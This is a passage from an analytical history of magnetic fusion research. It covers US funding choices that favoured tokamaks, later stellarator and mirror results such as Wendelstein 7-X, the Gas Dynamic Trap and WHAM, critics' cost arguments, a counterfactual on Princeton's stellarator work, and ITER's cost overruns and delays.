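In response to its advisers, DOE held a small competition for new ideas. It received 24 applications and funded three, at a total of $1.2 million a year from 1993 to 1995, or about a third of 1 per cent of the 1994 fusion budget. DOE estimated that a "healthy, but constrained" programme of alternatives would cost about $100 million a year. OTA thought that less than $20 million would pay for a good deal of work, including theoretical studies, new experiments on LSX and ATF, and more research on inertial fusion, which uses lasers or particle beams to compress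 a pellet of fuel.

By then tokamaks dominated the budget. Of the $373 million that DOE requested for 1995, 88 per cent was for three of them: 41 per cent for ITER, 33 per cent for the proposed Tokamak Physics Experiment (TPX) at Princeton and 14 per cent for TFTR. The money was somewhat less concentrated than these shares suggest, because about half of the ITER and TPX funding went on supporting work, some of which could have been useful to other designs. The request also excluded the $176 million that DOE's weapons programme was spending on inertial fusion, the largest American alternative to the tokamak.

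### Congress changes course

Congress complained about the narrowing but had also contributed to it. In the early 1960s it twice told the AEC to choose among its five approaches, and the AEC refused because it was too soon. Congressional committees then asked for more attention to alternatives in 1974, 1978 and 1979, when money was plentiful. In 1984 the House appropriations committee praised a broad programme that included mirrors and other concepts, but it also proposed cutting $64 million from the fusion budget that year.

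In 1995 Congress told DOE to restructure the programme around fusion science for fiscal 1996, with "increased attention to concept development, and alternative approaches to fusion". It also cut the budget from $373 million to $244 million, by Rowberg's figures. That is a reduction of about a third, though he describes it as 40 per cent. He attributes the cut largely to a wish to control federal spending, made easier by the lack of urgent worry about energy.

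The cut ended TPX, which would have been the first new American tokamak in two decades, and in 1998 Congress told DOE to leave ITER. By 2000 DOE was spending more on alternatives and still running two medium-sized tokamaks, but its fusion programme was smaller in real terms than at any time since the early 1970s.

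## What stellarators and mirrors achieved later, 1980 to 2026

Work on stellarators and mirrors continued outside the United States after American physicists had largely left them. Fusion physicists usually summarise a plasma's performance by its triple product, which is its density multiplied by its ion temperature and energy confinement time. In 1969 T-3's triple product was about 200 times that of Princeton's Model C stellarator. Today the best tokamak result is about seven times the best stellarator result and about 600 times the best mirror result.

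### Why a stellarator leaks heat

The coils that twist a stellarator's field also make it uneven. A field line running round the ring passes through alternating strong and weak patches, called ripples, and each weak patch acts as a small magnetic mirror. A particle moving mostly sideways to the field line can bounce inside one patch instead of travelling round the ring. The twist works by carrying particles between the upper and lower halves of the tube, so it doesn't help a trapped particle, which keeps drifting the same way, often outward, until a collision knocks it out of the patch.

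A short calculation gives the size of the leak. If particles move a distance s in a random direction every t seconds, they spread at a rate of about s²/t. A trapped particle drifts at speed v for the time t between collisions, so s = vt. If a fraction f of the particles is trapped, the diffusion coefficient is roughly

D ≈ f v² t.

The drift speed v rises in proportion to temperature, and the time between collisions rises as temperature to the 3/2 power. Because the leak depends on the square of v multiplied by that time, it grows as the 7/2 power of temperature. Doubling the temperature makes it 11 times worse, whereas under Bohm's rule it would only double. Deeper ripples trap more particles and hold each one longer, so the leak also grows as the 3/2 power of the ripple's depth. A tenfold cut in the ripple would reduce the leak about thirtyfold.

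Neoclassical transport is heat loss caused by drifts and collisions. *Tokamak to Stellarator Conversion using Permanent Magnets* (Madeira and Jorge, 2024) says researchers long considered it the stellarator's main drawback. It does not explain the losses in Model C, which rose only in proportion to temperature. But because of it, even a stellarator free of Bohm diffusion would have failed at fusion temperatures.

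### Germany and Japan continue

West German physicists at Garching soon showed that a stellarator could confine plasma far longer than Bohm's formula predicted. By 1980 their W7-A machine could run with no net current in the plasma. Wurzel and Hsu list a confinement time of 16.5 milliseconds for it, at an ion temperature of 0.5 keV. Its plasma was about 10 centimetres in radius, in a field of about 3.5 tesla. By the formula used earlier for T-3, this was between 50 and 90 times the Bohm confinement time, depending on whether one uses the electron or the ion temperature. T-3's ratio had been between 25 and 65.

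In 1969 Artsimovich told American audiences that the failure to confine plasma was specific to the stellarator. W7-A's result suggests that the problem was limited to the stellarators Princeton had built. W7-A used the same kind of corkscrew windings as Model C, but on a circular ring instead of a racetrack.

Japan built the largest machine with corkscrew windings, the Large Helical Device (LHD), which began operating at Toki in 1998. Two superconducting coils wind continuously around a ring 3.9 metres in radius. The coils' shape determined most of the ripple, but the operators found they could reduce the leak by shifting the plasma slightly towards the centre of the ring. LHD's best triple product, from 2008, was 5.2 × 10¹⁹ keV seconds per cubic metre, about half a million times Model C's. In 2013 it also held a less dense plasma for about 48 minutes with 1.2 megawatts of heating. A tokamak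 relying on its transformer could not have run nearly as long, but radio waves can also drive a tokamak's current. In 2003 a small Japanese tokamak, TRIAM-1M, used them to hold a plasma for more than five hours.

### Quasi-symmetry

A tokamak avoids the ripple problem because it is the same all the way round, and this symmetry keeps each particle close to its magnetic surface. In 1983 Allen Boozer, a theorist at Princeton, showed that a stellarator can have similar protection, even though its coils seem to rule it out. He wrote the equations for a particle's drift in coordinates that follow the field lines, and found that the drift depends on the field's strength but not its direction. A field can therefore twist through space in a complicated way and still confine particles as a symmetrical one would, if its strength has a symmetry, a property called quasi-symmetry.

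One way to picture it is to cut open a magnetic surface and lay it flat as a rectangle, with the long way round the ring running across and the short way running up. On this rectangle, draw contours of equal field strength. A tokamak's contours are horizontal lines. An ordinary stellarator's contours include closed loops around weak spots, where particles become trapped and drift away. In a quasi-symmetric stellarator all the contours are straight and parallel, so the field strength depends only on a single combination of the two angles,

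B = B(Mθ − Nφ),

where θ is the angle the short way, φ the angle the long way, and M and N are whole numbers. If N is zero, the contours are horizontal, as in a tokamak, and the field is quasi-axisymmetric. If neither is zero, they slant, and the field is quasi-helical. Particles can still be trapped, but the drift on one part of each bounce cancels the drift on the other.

The German group chose a looser condition, called quasi-isodynamic, for its next large machine. The contours of magnetic field strength close around the tube the short way but need not be straight. A trapped particle still drifts, but on average it moves around the tube rather than out of it.

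Boozer had shown what kind of field would be sufficient, but nobody knew whether one could exist in a ring. In 1988 Jürgen Nührenberg and Regine Zille, at Garching, found quasi-helical examples by computer. Three years later David Garren and Boozer argued that the symmetry could not in general be exact throughout a plasma, because the equations impose more conditions than there are adjustable quantities. The practical question became how small the error could be. In 2022 Matt Landreman and Elizabeth Paul published designs in which, for an average field of 1 tesla, the departures from symmetry were about as weak as the Earth's magnetic field.

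### From a shape to a set of coils

Designers usually start with the plasma they want and describe its outer surface with a few dozen numbers. The shape of that surface, together with the plasma's pressure and current, determines the field everywhere inside, which a computer calculates. The program then measures how far the field departs from quasi-symmetry, or how quickly particles would leak, changes the numbers slightly and repeats the calculation. After many thousands of trials the designers have a good field, but they still have to design a machine to produce it.

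The second stage is to find coils. The field lines should run along the plasma's surface and never cross it, so the program adds up the square of the field component that crosses the surface and adjusts the coils to make the total as small as possible. Madeira and Jorge describe this procedure for magnets rather than coils. Most designs end up with a ring of separate coils, each bent into an irregular shape.

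The Helically Symmetric Experiment (HSX) at the University of Wisconsin, which started in 1999, was the first machine built to be quasi-symmetric. Its physicists could break the symmetry with extra coils, and in 2007 they reported that electrons lost heat more slowly when the symmetry was intact. This was good evidence for the theory because the rest of the machine stayed the same, though HSX was too small to test reactor conditions.

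The coils were much harder to build than to calculate. Princeton returned to stellarators with the National Compact Stellarator Experiment (NCSX), a quasi-axisymmetric machine with 18 irregular coils around a ring 1.4 metres in radius. Its builders had to place the conductors within a millimetre or two of their calculated positions, because small errors in the field can destroy the surfaces that hold the plasma. By 2008 the estimated cost had risen from $102 million to about $170 million, and expected completion had slipped from 2009 to 2013. DOE cancelled the machine that May, citing the cost, the delays and the remaining uncertainty about both.

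The cancellation of NCSX counts against the idea that stellarators lacked only money, since the United States funded this advanced one and then could not build it on budget. It is not evidence against quasi-symmetry, because NCSX never made a plasma.

The German group met the same difficulty and carried on. Its Wendelstein 7-X (W7-X), at Greifswald on the Baltic coast, has 50 irregular superconducting coils, each about 3.5 metres high. Madeira and Jorge report that the coils had to be accurate to about 0.1 per cent of their radius, and that the largest assembly error was under 4.4 millimetres. Engineers surveyed the parts during assembly and recalculated the best positions for the remaining ones. *Ten years of Wendelstein 7-X* (2025), an anniversary account by the Max Planck Institute for Plasma Physics (IPP), dates the start of assembly to April 2005 and the first plasma to December 2015.

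Some physicists are now looking for simpler ways to shape the field. A small machine called MUSE, also quasi-axisymmetric, uses round coils like a tokamak's and twists the field with permanent magnets. Madeira and Jorge propose converting ISTTOK, a small Portuguese tokamak, into a stellarator by replacing its transformer with such magnets, which they note would reverse Princeton's conversion of Model C. Permanent magnets are too weak for this in a reactor, whose field would probably exceed 5 tesla.

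### Testing Wendelstein 7-X

W7-X was designed to have low neoclassical losses, and Craig Beidler and colleagues tested whether it did in a 2021 *Nature* paper. They took the measured temperature and density of one of the machine's best plasmas and calculated how much heat the same plasma would lose in less optimised stellarators of the same size and magnetic field. The neoclassical losses alone would have exceeded the heating power W7-X had used, so those stellarators could not have sustained the plasma with the same heating, and the optimisation must have worked. The comparison relies on calculated losses for machines that do not exist at that size, but W7-X's temperature and density were measured, and its designers had predicted the improvement two decades earlier.

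Once the ripple losses were low, turbulence became the main cause of heat loss. In plasmas with an even density, small eddies driven by the fall in ion temperature from the centre to the edge carried most of the heat out, and adding more power did not make the ions hotter. *Overview of Wendelstein 7-X high-performance operation* (Grulke, 2025) reports that this turbulence weakens sharply when the density is much higher in the centre than at the edge. The rate at which turbulence spreads heat then falls about fivefold, from roughly 1.2 to 0.25 square metres per second. For comparison, Bohm's formula gives 50 square metres per second at 2 keV in W7-X's usual field of 2.5 tesla.

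In 2024 the operators used this effect to set the stellarator record. They started the plasma with microwaves, then switched to beams of neutral atoms alone. Over several seconds the density rose and became concentrated in the centre, until the central density was about 2.5 times that near the edge. They then turned the microwaves back on. The ions reached about 3 keV, roughly what neoclassical losses alone would allow, and the plasma held its heat 30 to 40 per cent longer than a formula fitted to earlier stellarators predicts. The triple product was 1.13 × 10²⁰. These conditions lasted about two seconds and could last no longer than the beams could fire.

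The long pulse of May 2025 used pellets of frozen hydrogen instead of the beams to deliver fuel deep inside the plasma. Oak Ridge, which had closed its own large stellarator in 1994, supplied the pellet injector. IPP's *Wendelstein 7-X sets new performance records in fusion research* (2025) reports that the injector fired about 90 pellets over 43 seconds while microwaves heated the plasma to more than 20 million degrees. Grulke puts the triple product at about half the 2024 record.

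IPP first announced that this beat every tokamak at long durations, but added a correction four weeks later. Physicists from JET, the large European tokamak in England, had told it of unpublished results with similar triple products, sustained for up to 60 seconds. The two machines are therefore level, though W7-X holds about a third as much plasma. *The PULSE regime* (Dinklage, von Stechow and colleagues, 2026) makes the same comparison. It also reports that these long-lasting plasmas held their heat for 0.8 to 1.1 times as long as the formula for earlier stellarators predicts, which is ordinary for a stellarator of W7-X's size. The advance was that the operators could keep a dense, hot plasma going.

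Dinklage and colleagues report central temperatures above 2 keV and densities above 1.5 × 10²⁰ per cubic metre, which implies a confinement time of roughly 0.2 seconds. The pulse lasted about 200 confinement times. This duration shows that the conditions were steady but, as with T-3's 50 milliseconds, does not measure how well the plasma was insulated.

Another plasma in the same campaign lasted 363 seconds and absorbed 1.8 gigajoules, at an average power of about 5 megawatts. Its net current stayed below 3,000 amperes, whereas T-3 needed tens of thousands in a far smaller plasma. The discharge ended because the equipment that carries the microwaves overheated, not because the plasma became unstable.

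W7-X has not yet met its hardest goals, which include holding a plasma for 30 minutes and reaching a high beta, the ratio of the plasma's pressure to the magnetic field's pressure. A high beta makes better use of expensive magnets, and according to IPP's *Wendelstein 7-X* (2026), this design needs 4 to 5 per cent to confine the fast helium nuclei that would keep a reactor hot. So far it has reached 2.8 per cent, and only after the operators reduced the field to about 70 per cent of its normal strength, which halves the magnetic pressure. IPP estimates that reaching the target requires up to 30 megawatts of heating. In January 2026 it began a three-year project with two German universities and an industrial partner to develop microwave sources twice as powerful as the machine's original ones.

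IPP has scheduled the next experiments on Wendelstein 7-X for September to December 2026 and February to April 2027 (*Wendelstein 7-X Call for Proposals*). The United States will take part, and in May 2026 DOE announced a ten-year agreement to work on the German machine (*DOE announces 10-year partnership on W7-X stellarator*, Nuclear News, 2026).

### Mirrors in Novosibirsk and Wisconsin

After the American programme closed, the main centre for mirror research was the Budker Institute in Novosibirsk. Its Gas Dynamic Trap, which dates from the 1980s, deals with the open ends in a different way from Livermore's tandem mirrors. Ordinary mirrors need collisions to be rare, but the Gas Dynamic Trap has a long, fairly dense plasma in which they are frequent, and it leaks like a bottle of gas with a small hole. The holding time is proportional to

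L × R / v,

where L is the length of the trap, R the ratio of the field at the ends to the field in the middle, and v the typical speed of the ions. Doubling the field at the ends doubles the holding time. In a conventional mirror the gain is only logarithmic.

This design needs only round coils, without Ioffe's extra windings. The plasma flowing out beyond the ends, where the field lines curve the other way, helps hold the column in place. A voltage applied at the edge makes the plasma rotate, which limits the damage from any remaining instability.

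Mirrors had always suffered from cold electrons, because heat travels easily along field lines, and in a mirror the lines run out to the end walls. In 2015 Peter Bagryansky and colleagues reported an average electron temperature of 660 eV in the centre of the Gas Dynamic Trap, and more than 900 eV in a few shots. They measured it by Thomson scattering, the method the Culham team had used on T-3. These temperatures were at least three times the previous best for comparable mirrors, and the team reached them by adding 0.7 megawatts of microwaves to 5 megawatts of neutral beams. Fast ions from the beams lose their energy mostly to electrons, and lose it more slowly when the electrons are hot, so tripling the electron temperature lets a fast ion last about five times longer.

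A mirror in 2015 had electrons nearly as hot as a tokamak's in 1969. This contradicts the claim that open ends must keep the electrons cold, but the high temperature lasted only about a millisecond and is little evidence of how a reactor would perform.

The Wisconsin High-temperature-superconductor Axisymmetric Mirror (WHAM), which made its first plasma in July 2024, is testing whether stronger magnets can improve mirrors further. The coil at each end produces 17 tesla, using a superconducting tape that works in much stronger fields than older superconducting wire. With such coils, designers can plug the ends of a tandem mirror with small, simple magnets instead of the 375-ton ones built for MFTF-B. Wurzel and Hsu's August 2025 tables, which include only peer-reviewed results, have no figures for WHAM. Its magnets are a proven advance, but they don't show that it holds heat well.

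### The concepts on one measure

The table gives triple products in keV seconds per cubic metre. W7-X's figure comes from Grulke and the rest from Wurzel and Hsu. The early results come from different periods because some of these concepts hardly existed in 1969.

| Concept | Early result | Best result | Ion temperature at best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokamak | 2.0 × 10¹⁶ (T-3, 1969) | 7.9 × 10²⁰ (TFTR, 1995) | 43 keV |
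| Stellarator | 1.0 × 10¹⁴ (Model C, 1969) | 1.1 × 10²⁰ (W7-X, 2024) | 3 keV |
| Mirror | 3.0 × 10¹⁴ (TMX-U, 1984) | 1.3 × 10¹⁸ (GOL-3, 2007) | 2 keV |
| Straight pinch | 3.3 × 10¹⁵ (ZaP, 2003) | 1.2 × 10¹⁸ (FuZE, 2022) | 2.4 keV |
| Field-reversed configuration | 7.1 × 10¹⁶ (LSX, 1993) | 2.3 × 10¹⁷ (C-2W, 2021) | 3.5 keV |
| Reversed-field pinch | 1.0 × 10¹³ (ETA-BETA I, 1977) | 1.9 × 10¹⁷ (MST, 2009) | 1.3 keV |
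| Spheromak | 1.6 × 10¹⁵ (CTX, 1990) | 1.1 × 10¹⁷ (SSPX, 2007) | 0.5 keV |

Zap Energy runs FuZE and TAE Technologies runs C-2W; both are private companies. GOL-3, another Novosibirsk machine, was a chain of mirrors heated by a short burst from a powerful electron beam. IPP puts the requirement for a power plant at 3 × 10²¹, so TFTR fell short by a factor of four and W7-X by a factor of 27.

Between the dates in the table, stellarators improved more than a millionfold and tokamaks about 40,000-fold, but tokamaks took half as long and reached a higher level. MIT's Alcator C, a compact tokamak, reached 1.2 × 10²⁰ in 1984. By this measure, the best stellarator of 2024 was forty years behind tokamaks, although its ions were twice as hot as Alcator C's.

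Plasmas with similar triple products can have very different temperatures. LHD's best value nearly equals the 6.2 × 10¹⁹ that W7-X reached in 2017, but LHD's ions were at 0.47 keV and W7-X's at 3.5 keV. LHD made up the difference with higher density, which would not work in a reactor because almost no fusion takes place at 0.47 keV. TFTR's record triple product relied on ions at 43 keV, which is hotter than the useful range. JET later produced more fusion power relative to its heating power, with a lower triple product.

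The measure is also unfair to some mirrors. *Progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain* (Wurzel and Hsu, 2021) assumes that the ions have an ordinary spread of energies and leaves out fast ions from beams, which hold most of the energy in the Gas Dynamic Trap. The trap's entry, 3.0 × 10¹⁵, describes only the cooler plasma around the fast ions, at 0.45 keV.

Even so, the mirror compares badly with a tokamak of its own size. The Gas Dynamic Trap's plasma is about 7 metres long and 14 centimetres in radius, so its volume is about the same as T-3's. Despite several megawatts of heating and half a century of additional knowledge, its main plasma has a triple product about a seventh of T-3's. Unequal budgets do not explain this gap, though they can explain why nobody has built a mirror as large as TFTR.

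The three tokamaks with the highest values, TFTR, JET and Japan's JT-60U, were larger than the W7-X stellarator or at least as costly to run. W7-X's best value is within the range of tokamaks of broadly similar size. Germany's ASDEX Upgrade reached 2.2 × 10¹⁹, a fifth of W7-X's best, and DIII-D in California reached 3.7 × 10²⁰, more than three times W7-X's best. Tokamaks also outnumber stellarators by about five to one, according to an estimate by Madeira and Jorge, so the best tokamak would probably be ahead even if the two designs were equally good.

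The gap shows that only tokamaks have brought a magnetically confined plasma close to breakeven. No one has built a stellarator of TFTR's size, so the gap doesn't show how one would have performed with similar funding. It also doesn't settle which design would make the best power plant. Wurzel and Hsu stress that cost, reliability and public acceptance matter as much as performance, and that the concepts with the best results may not be the first to be widely used.

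### What was possible in 1969

Some of these advances were not yet possible when Princeton converted Model C. Boozer's 1983 argument about quasi-symmetry was theoretical and required no computer, so someone might have found it earlier. But designing a machine based on it did require computers. VMEC, the program that Grulke's team still uses to calculate W7-X's field, also dates from 1983, and IPP says that only supercomputers made it possible to work out the shapes of the coils. The steady megawatt microwave sources that heat W7-X came later.

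Other results needed much less. W7-A used corkscrew windings of a type Princeton was using by the late 1950s and neutral beams that Oak Ridge and Princeton were developing in the early 1970s. By about 1975, a laboratory that had kept a round stellarator running could have tested whether Bohm's formula applied to it.

The mirror results also depended partly on later technology and partly on later ideas. WHAM's magnets depend on a class of superconductors discovered in 1986. The Gas Dynamic Trap's round coils could have been built in the 1960s, but Vladimir Mirnov and Dmitri Ryutov did not propose the design until 1979, and the device reached its highest electron temperatures only once a suitable microwave source was available.

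## What the early convergence cost fusion

Converging early on the tokamak could have harmed fusion research by delaying fusion power by years, breaking up teams before they produced their data, committing the field to a design that makes a poor power plant, and leaving it dependent on one enormous machine, ITER. There is good evidence that teams broke up and data was lost, but nobody has shown that another design would have delivered fusion power sooner.

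### The critics' case

*Fusion Research with a Future*, a 1997 article by Robert Hirsch, Gerald Kulcinski and Ramy Shanny in *Issues in Science and Technology*, attacked the American fusion programme. They estimated that about 85 per cent of it was related to tokamaks. They agreed that the "stampede to tokamaks" had brought great gains in understanding and performance, but argued that the programme had confused the goal of commercial fusion power with that of getting fusion power from a tokamak, which they thought utilities would never buy. They warned that if the United States helped to build ITER, it could not seriously explore anything else for at least a decade.

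Hirsch had run the AEC's fusion programme when it chose to build TFTR, and had pushed Princeton into building a bigger machine than its physicists wanted. His criticism carries some weight because it went against his own record. But he was not a neutral judge. He and his co-authors measured the tokamak against the criteria of good economics, public acceptance and simple regulation, which a panel of the electric utilities' research institute had drawn up in 1994. Hirsch had been a member of that panel.

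In the Physics World article *Fusion energy* (Perkins, 1997), the Livermore physicist John Perkins wrote that the world's fusion researchers had "prematurely concentrated on a single route". He considered the tokamak the best research tool available and wanted governments to keep funding it. But he thought its complexity, high capital cost and low power for its size might make it unsellable, and that other approaches should be ready if it failed.

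### A poor power plant

Deuterium and tritium release 80 per cent of their fusion energy as fast neutrons, which make the surrounding metal brittle and radioactive. Hirsch and his co-authors expected that robots would have to rebuild the inside of a reactor every few years, shutting the plant for months each time. The plant would also have to make its own tritium, on the order of 100 kilograms a year, by exposing lithium to the neutrons.

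Hirsch raised more objections in *Fusion Research*, a 2015 article in *Issues in Science and Technology*. A disruption in ITER could expose parts of the wall to ten times the heat load that melts them. ITER's superconducting magnets will store more than 40 gigajoules, about as much energy as ten tons of TNT, and could release it if they suddenly lost superconductivity. He expected regulators to require a huge and expensive containment building.

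A drawback of the tokamak is a cost of convergence only if a neglected design would have avoided it. Other designs would have shared most of these drawbacks. The neutrons and the tritium come with the fuel, and a large stellarator also needs superconducting magnets. Disruptions are the main exception, because they come from the tokamak's large plasma current.

The dispute over price is harder to settle. The 1997 critics cited a Livermore estimate that ITER's core would cost about 30 times as much as the core of a fission reactor producing similar heat. Hirsch later used mass as a rough guide to cost and gave a ratio of more than 60. He credited this figure to Livermore in 2015 and to Oak Ridge in 2017, in *Necessary and sufficient conditions for practical fusion power* (Hirsch, 2017).

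In *Commentaries on Criticisms of Magnetic Fusion* (Stacey, 1999), Weston Stacey of the Georgia Institute of Technology answered the 1997 article. He pointed out that the core usually accounts for less than 10 per cent of a fission plant's direct cost. He said a tokamak's electricity should cost only about 50 per cent more than an advanced fission plant's.

The core's small share of a plant's cost does not answer the objection, and Hirsch was right that utilities would not want a copy of ITER. If the core is 10 per cent of a fission plant's cost and a fusion core costs 30 times as much, the whole fusion plant costs 0.9 + 0.1 × 30 = 3.9 times as much. To bring that down to 1.5 times, the fusion core could cost no more than six times as much as the fission core. Fusion's cheaper fuel would help a little, but Stacey's projection mainly depended on tokamaks becoming much better than ITER. *Prospects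 for toroidal fusion reactors* puts electricity from a plant with ITER's costs and performance at about 13 cents a kilowatt-hour, and at about 6 cents with improved plasma physics and cheaper engineering.

Even if power companies did not want a tokamak, they might not have wanted one of its rivals either. Stacey compared design studies of several reactors, each based on the physics its supporters expected, and found that electricity from a tokamak, a stellarator and a reversed-field pinch would cost about the same. Perkins thought power companies would see no difference between a tokamak and a stellarator, so if one was too expensive, the other might be too. He had more hope for inertial fusion, in which a flowing liquid could protect the chamber walls from the neutrons.

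Hirsch and his co-authors wanted to change the fuel as well as the machine. They estimated that the United States had spent more than $12 billion, in 1996 dollars, on ways of confining deuterium and tritium, and probably much less than 1 per cent of that on concepts for fuels that produce few or no neutrons. Those fuels are much harder to use. According to Stacey, a mixture of deuterium and helium-3 needs a triple product 25 to 50 times higher, and at the same plasma pressure each cubic metre yields 75 to 100 times less power. By 2017 Hirsch favoured hydrogen and boron, though he acknowledged that the physics was harder. In the 1990s no magnetic machine had reached breakeven even with deuterium and tritium, the easiest fuel, so it made sense to work on that fuel first.

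### Lost teams and missing data

In 1995 the Office of Technology Assessment found no alternative that "appears superior to the tokamak", but said there was too little information to judge the long-term prospects of many of them. Decades of experiments had revealed the tokamak's faults, while a little-tested concept could look attractive because its faults had not yet been found. The tandem mirror, for example, had looked better before the plugs in the TMX-U experiment failed at high density.

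This warning weakens any claim that DOE abandoned a better reactor. It also means that DOE, by closing experiments, gave up the evidence it needed to find out whether it had. The last detailed comparison of the magnetic concepts that DOE had sponsored was a January 1987 report, which came out before several of the machines meant to test them had run. In 1994 a Livermore team offered to assess new ideas for about $3.5 million a year, less than 1 per cent of the fusion budget. The team thought a first look at an undeveloped concept would cost a few hundred thousand dollars. Theory was too weak to predict how thin plasmas would behave, so calculation could not have replaced the closed experiments, but it could have ruled out bad ideas at little expense.

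The loss of people is harder to measure, since many of them moved to other fusion work. David Baldwin, who had appealed for money for the mirrors in 1986, was head of fusion at General Atomics by 1995. That year he and other laboratory leaders celebrated TFTR's 10 megawatts of fusion power in *White Paper on Magnetic Fusion Program Strategies* (Baldwin, Davidson and colleagues, 1995). Moves like his kept physicists' general knowledge in the field but broke up the groups that knew how to run a particular kind of machine. Hirsch and his co-authors thought the damage was repairable, because they expected trained fusion researchers to develop other concepts in much less than the forty years the field had needed to reach its present knowledge.

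Tokamak funding also paid for technologies that other concepts could use. Robert Conn, who advised DOE in 1992, lists several in *Reflections on Fusion's History and Implications for Fusion's Future* (Conn, 1999), including powerful neutral beams, large superconducting magnets, methods for cleaning and coating chamber walls, and materials that become less radioactive. Wendelstein 7-X, the large German stellarator, later relied on neutral beams to set its record.

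Stacey defended the emphasis on tokamaks but regretted that the United States had stopped or curtailed experiments on the alternatives. In 1999 he estimated that the triple product still had to rise by a factor of about 20 for a tokamak reactor and 1,000 for a stellarator reactor. By the threshold he used, Wendelstein 7-X's 2024 result reduced the stellarator's factor to about 90. Much of the stellarator's disadvantage in 1999 therefore came from how little had been built. Showing this took a very large machine and a quarter of a century, so DOE had not foolishly overlooked an inexpensive alternative.

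### Delay and money

Fusion has taken longer than its planners hoped. The US Energy Research and Development Administration's *Fusion Power by Magnetic Confinement Program Plan* (1976), which Hirsch had initiated the previous December, described five possible rates of progress. The table gives the expected date of a demonstration power plant at each rate, and the cost from 1978 until the plant's planned opening, in 1978 dollars.

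| Pace | Demonstration plant | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| I. Steady research | Perhaps never | Not given |
| II. Moderate expansion | About 2005 | $16.2 billion |
| III. Aggressive | 1998 | $15.5 billion |
| IV. Accelerated | About 1993 | $14.8 billion |
| V. Maximum effort | About 1990 | $20.1 billion |

The planners favoured the tokamak but did not intend to rely on it alone. At the aggressive pace, they set aside $2.6 billion to build tokamaks and $2.0 billion to build mirrors and other alternatives. They would assess tokamaks in 1979, mirrors in 1982 and the rest in 1985. If the tokamak fell short, a mirror power plant could follow in about 2004.

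Congress never provided this much money. The aggressive pace required $648 million in 1984 and $835 million in 1987, and the moderate pace required $413 million and $573 million. The actual appropriations in those years, converted to 1978 dollars with Rowberg's inflation figures, were roughly $300 million and $200 million. In 1987 fusion got about a quarter of what the aggressive pace required and little more than a third of what the moderate pace required. The aggressive plan would have cost about $35 billion in 1996 dollars, nearly three times the total that Hirsch and his co-authors gave for all spending since research began.

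The same thing happened on a smaller scale twenty years later. According to the American Institute of Physics (AIP), DOE planned in 1995 to open a demonstration plant by about 2025, on a budget of $366 million in 1996 that would rise to $860 million a year. Congress provided $244 million, and the House appropriations committee then recommended $225 million for the following year, according to a later AIP bulletin.

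The program might have missed these dates even with more money. The 1976 planners were seeking funds and assumed that most experiments would go well. They expected TFTR to start in mid-1981, but it was still under construction in 1982. Europe and Japan did not produce a fusion power plant either, although their fusion budgets were growing in the 1990s. Still, funding fell so far short of the plan that the absence of fusion power in 1998 is hardly evidence against the tokamak.

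Dividing the budget more evenly would have given the alternatives a better test but slowed the tokamak, and it probably would not have increased total funding. Conn argues that large changes in American fusion funding came from outside events such as the oil embargo, while scientific success brought only small gains. He concludes that the programme should stay balanced, with several lines of work ready for the next windfall.

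To show that convergence itself caused the delay, a critic would have to name a design that could have reached breakeven sooner with the same funding. The stellarator is the best candidate because it later came closest to the tokamak's performance.

### If Princeton had kept a stellarator

If Princeton had kept a small stellarator group when it converted Model C to a tokamak in 1969, the group would have needed a new machine with corkscrew windings on a circular ring. Princeton needed Model C's parts for the tokamak, and continuing to run it as a stellarator would have taught the group little, because it had already lost plasma at the Bohm rate for years. The new machine might have cost roughly as much as ORMAK, whose price of $2.19 million was about a quarter of Princeton's operating money for 1972. Oak Ridge had ORMAK running about two years after proposing it, so Princeton's new stellarator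 could have started in 1972 or 1973.

Its first task would have been to find out whether Bohm's formula applied to stellarators in general or only to the kind Princeton had built. For a plasma 10 centimetres in radius at 100 eV, in a field of 3.5 tesla, the formula gives a confinement time of about 1 millisecond. West Germany's W7-A, which had a plasma of that size, later achieved a confinement time at least 50 times what the formula gives for its own conditions. A laboratory that could measure temperature by laser scattering would easily have detected even a tenfold improvement.

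By about 1975 the Princeton group could also have borrowed neutral beams from the tokamak programme and heated the plasma without a current. That would have shown whether a stellarator still confined plasma well when no current ran through it. Experiments on W7-A settled this in 1980, so Princeton might have had the answer about five years earlier.

The group would have had much more trouble discovering the stellarator's worst fault. The ripple leak grows as the 7/2 power of temperature, so if nothing else changed, it would be about 36,000 times larger at a reactor's 10 keV than at W7-A's 0.5 keV. A reactor's larger ring and stronger field would cancel part of that increase, and electric fields in the plasma can limit it further. Even so, a leak too small to notice in a 1970s machine could have ruined a reactor, and the early results would have made the stellarator look better than it was.

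Theorists could have calculated the leak and warned the experimenters, who could then have reduced it somewhat by adjusting the windings or shifting the plasma. They could not have eliminated it by design, because quasi-symmetry and the computer methods for achieving it came only in the 1980s. An unbroken stellarator programme might have led to those ideas sooner, since theorists find problems to work on in experiments, but it would not have made the computers available sooner.

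Keeping a stellarator group at Princeton would more likely have helped in the 1980s. Allen Boozer, who proposed quasi-symmetry, worked there, but by then Princeton had no stellarator team to test his idea. With an experienced team and a working machine, it might have built a quasi-symmetric stellarator in the early 1990s, several years before Wisconsin's HSX. The coils were hard to make, however, as the later failure of NCSX shows.

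A good result in 1975 might also have changed how funding was divided. The Energy Research and Development Administration's 1976 plan listed the concepts it meant to test alongside the tokamak and the mirror, but did not include the stellarator. A working American stellarator would have been a strong candidate for that list and might have justified a larger successor in the early 1980s. That successor would have faced the same budget cuts as the mirrors.

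Keeping the group would therefore have cost little and probably been worthwhile. It might have produced advanced stellarators five to ten years sooner, but it offered no clear way to reach breakeven before TFTR. The United States would have benefited more than the world as a whole, because Germany and Japan continued the research and published their results.

### Dependence on ITER

Tokamaks hold heat better as they get larger, and ITER's designers needed a very large one to study a plasma heated mainly by its own fusion reactions. The governments involved agreed to share a single machine, so any delay to ITER also delays that research.

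ITER, which is very late, was supposed to cost €5.9 billion and start in 2016, according to *Brussels bets on fusion power in race for potential €2 trillion global market* (Feore, 2026). By 2016 the construction estimate had reached about €20 billion. In October 2025 the European Court of Auditors put Europe's contribution alone at €25.8 billion, an increase of €4.2 billion. Europe pays about 45 per cent of the construction costs, which suggests a total near €57 billion. This estimate is rough because the two figures may not cover the same items, and because the other members supply many of the parts themselves and do not have to publish what they spend.

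The dates have slipped just as badly. In 2018, ITER expected its first plasma at the end of 2025 (Research Professional News, *Fusion and medicines projects downplay auditors concerns*, 2018). It then had to repair defective components and decided to line the chamber with tungsten instead of beryllium, and Nuclear Engineering International reports that it abandoned the 2025 date. ITER's 2024 schedule puts the start of research in 2034 and the first use of deuterium and tritium in 2039.

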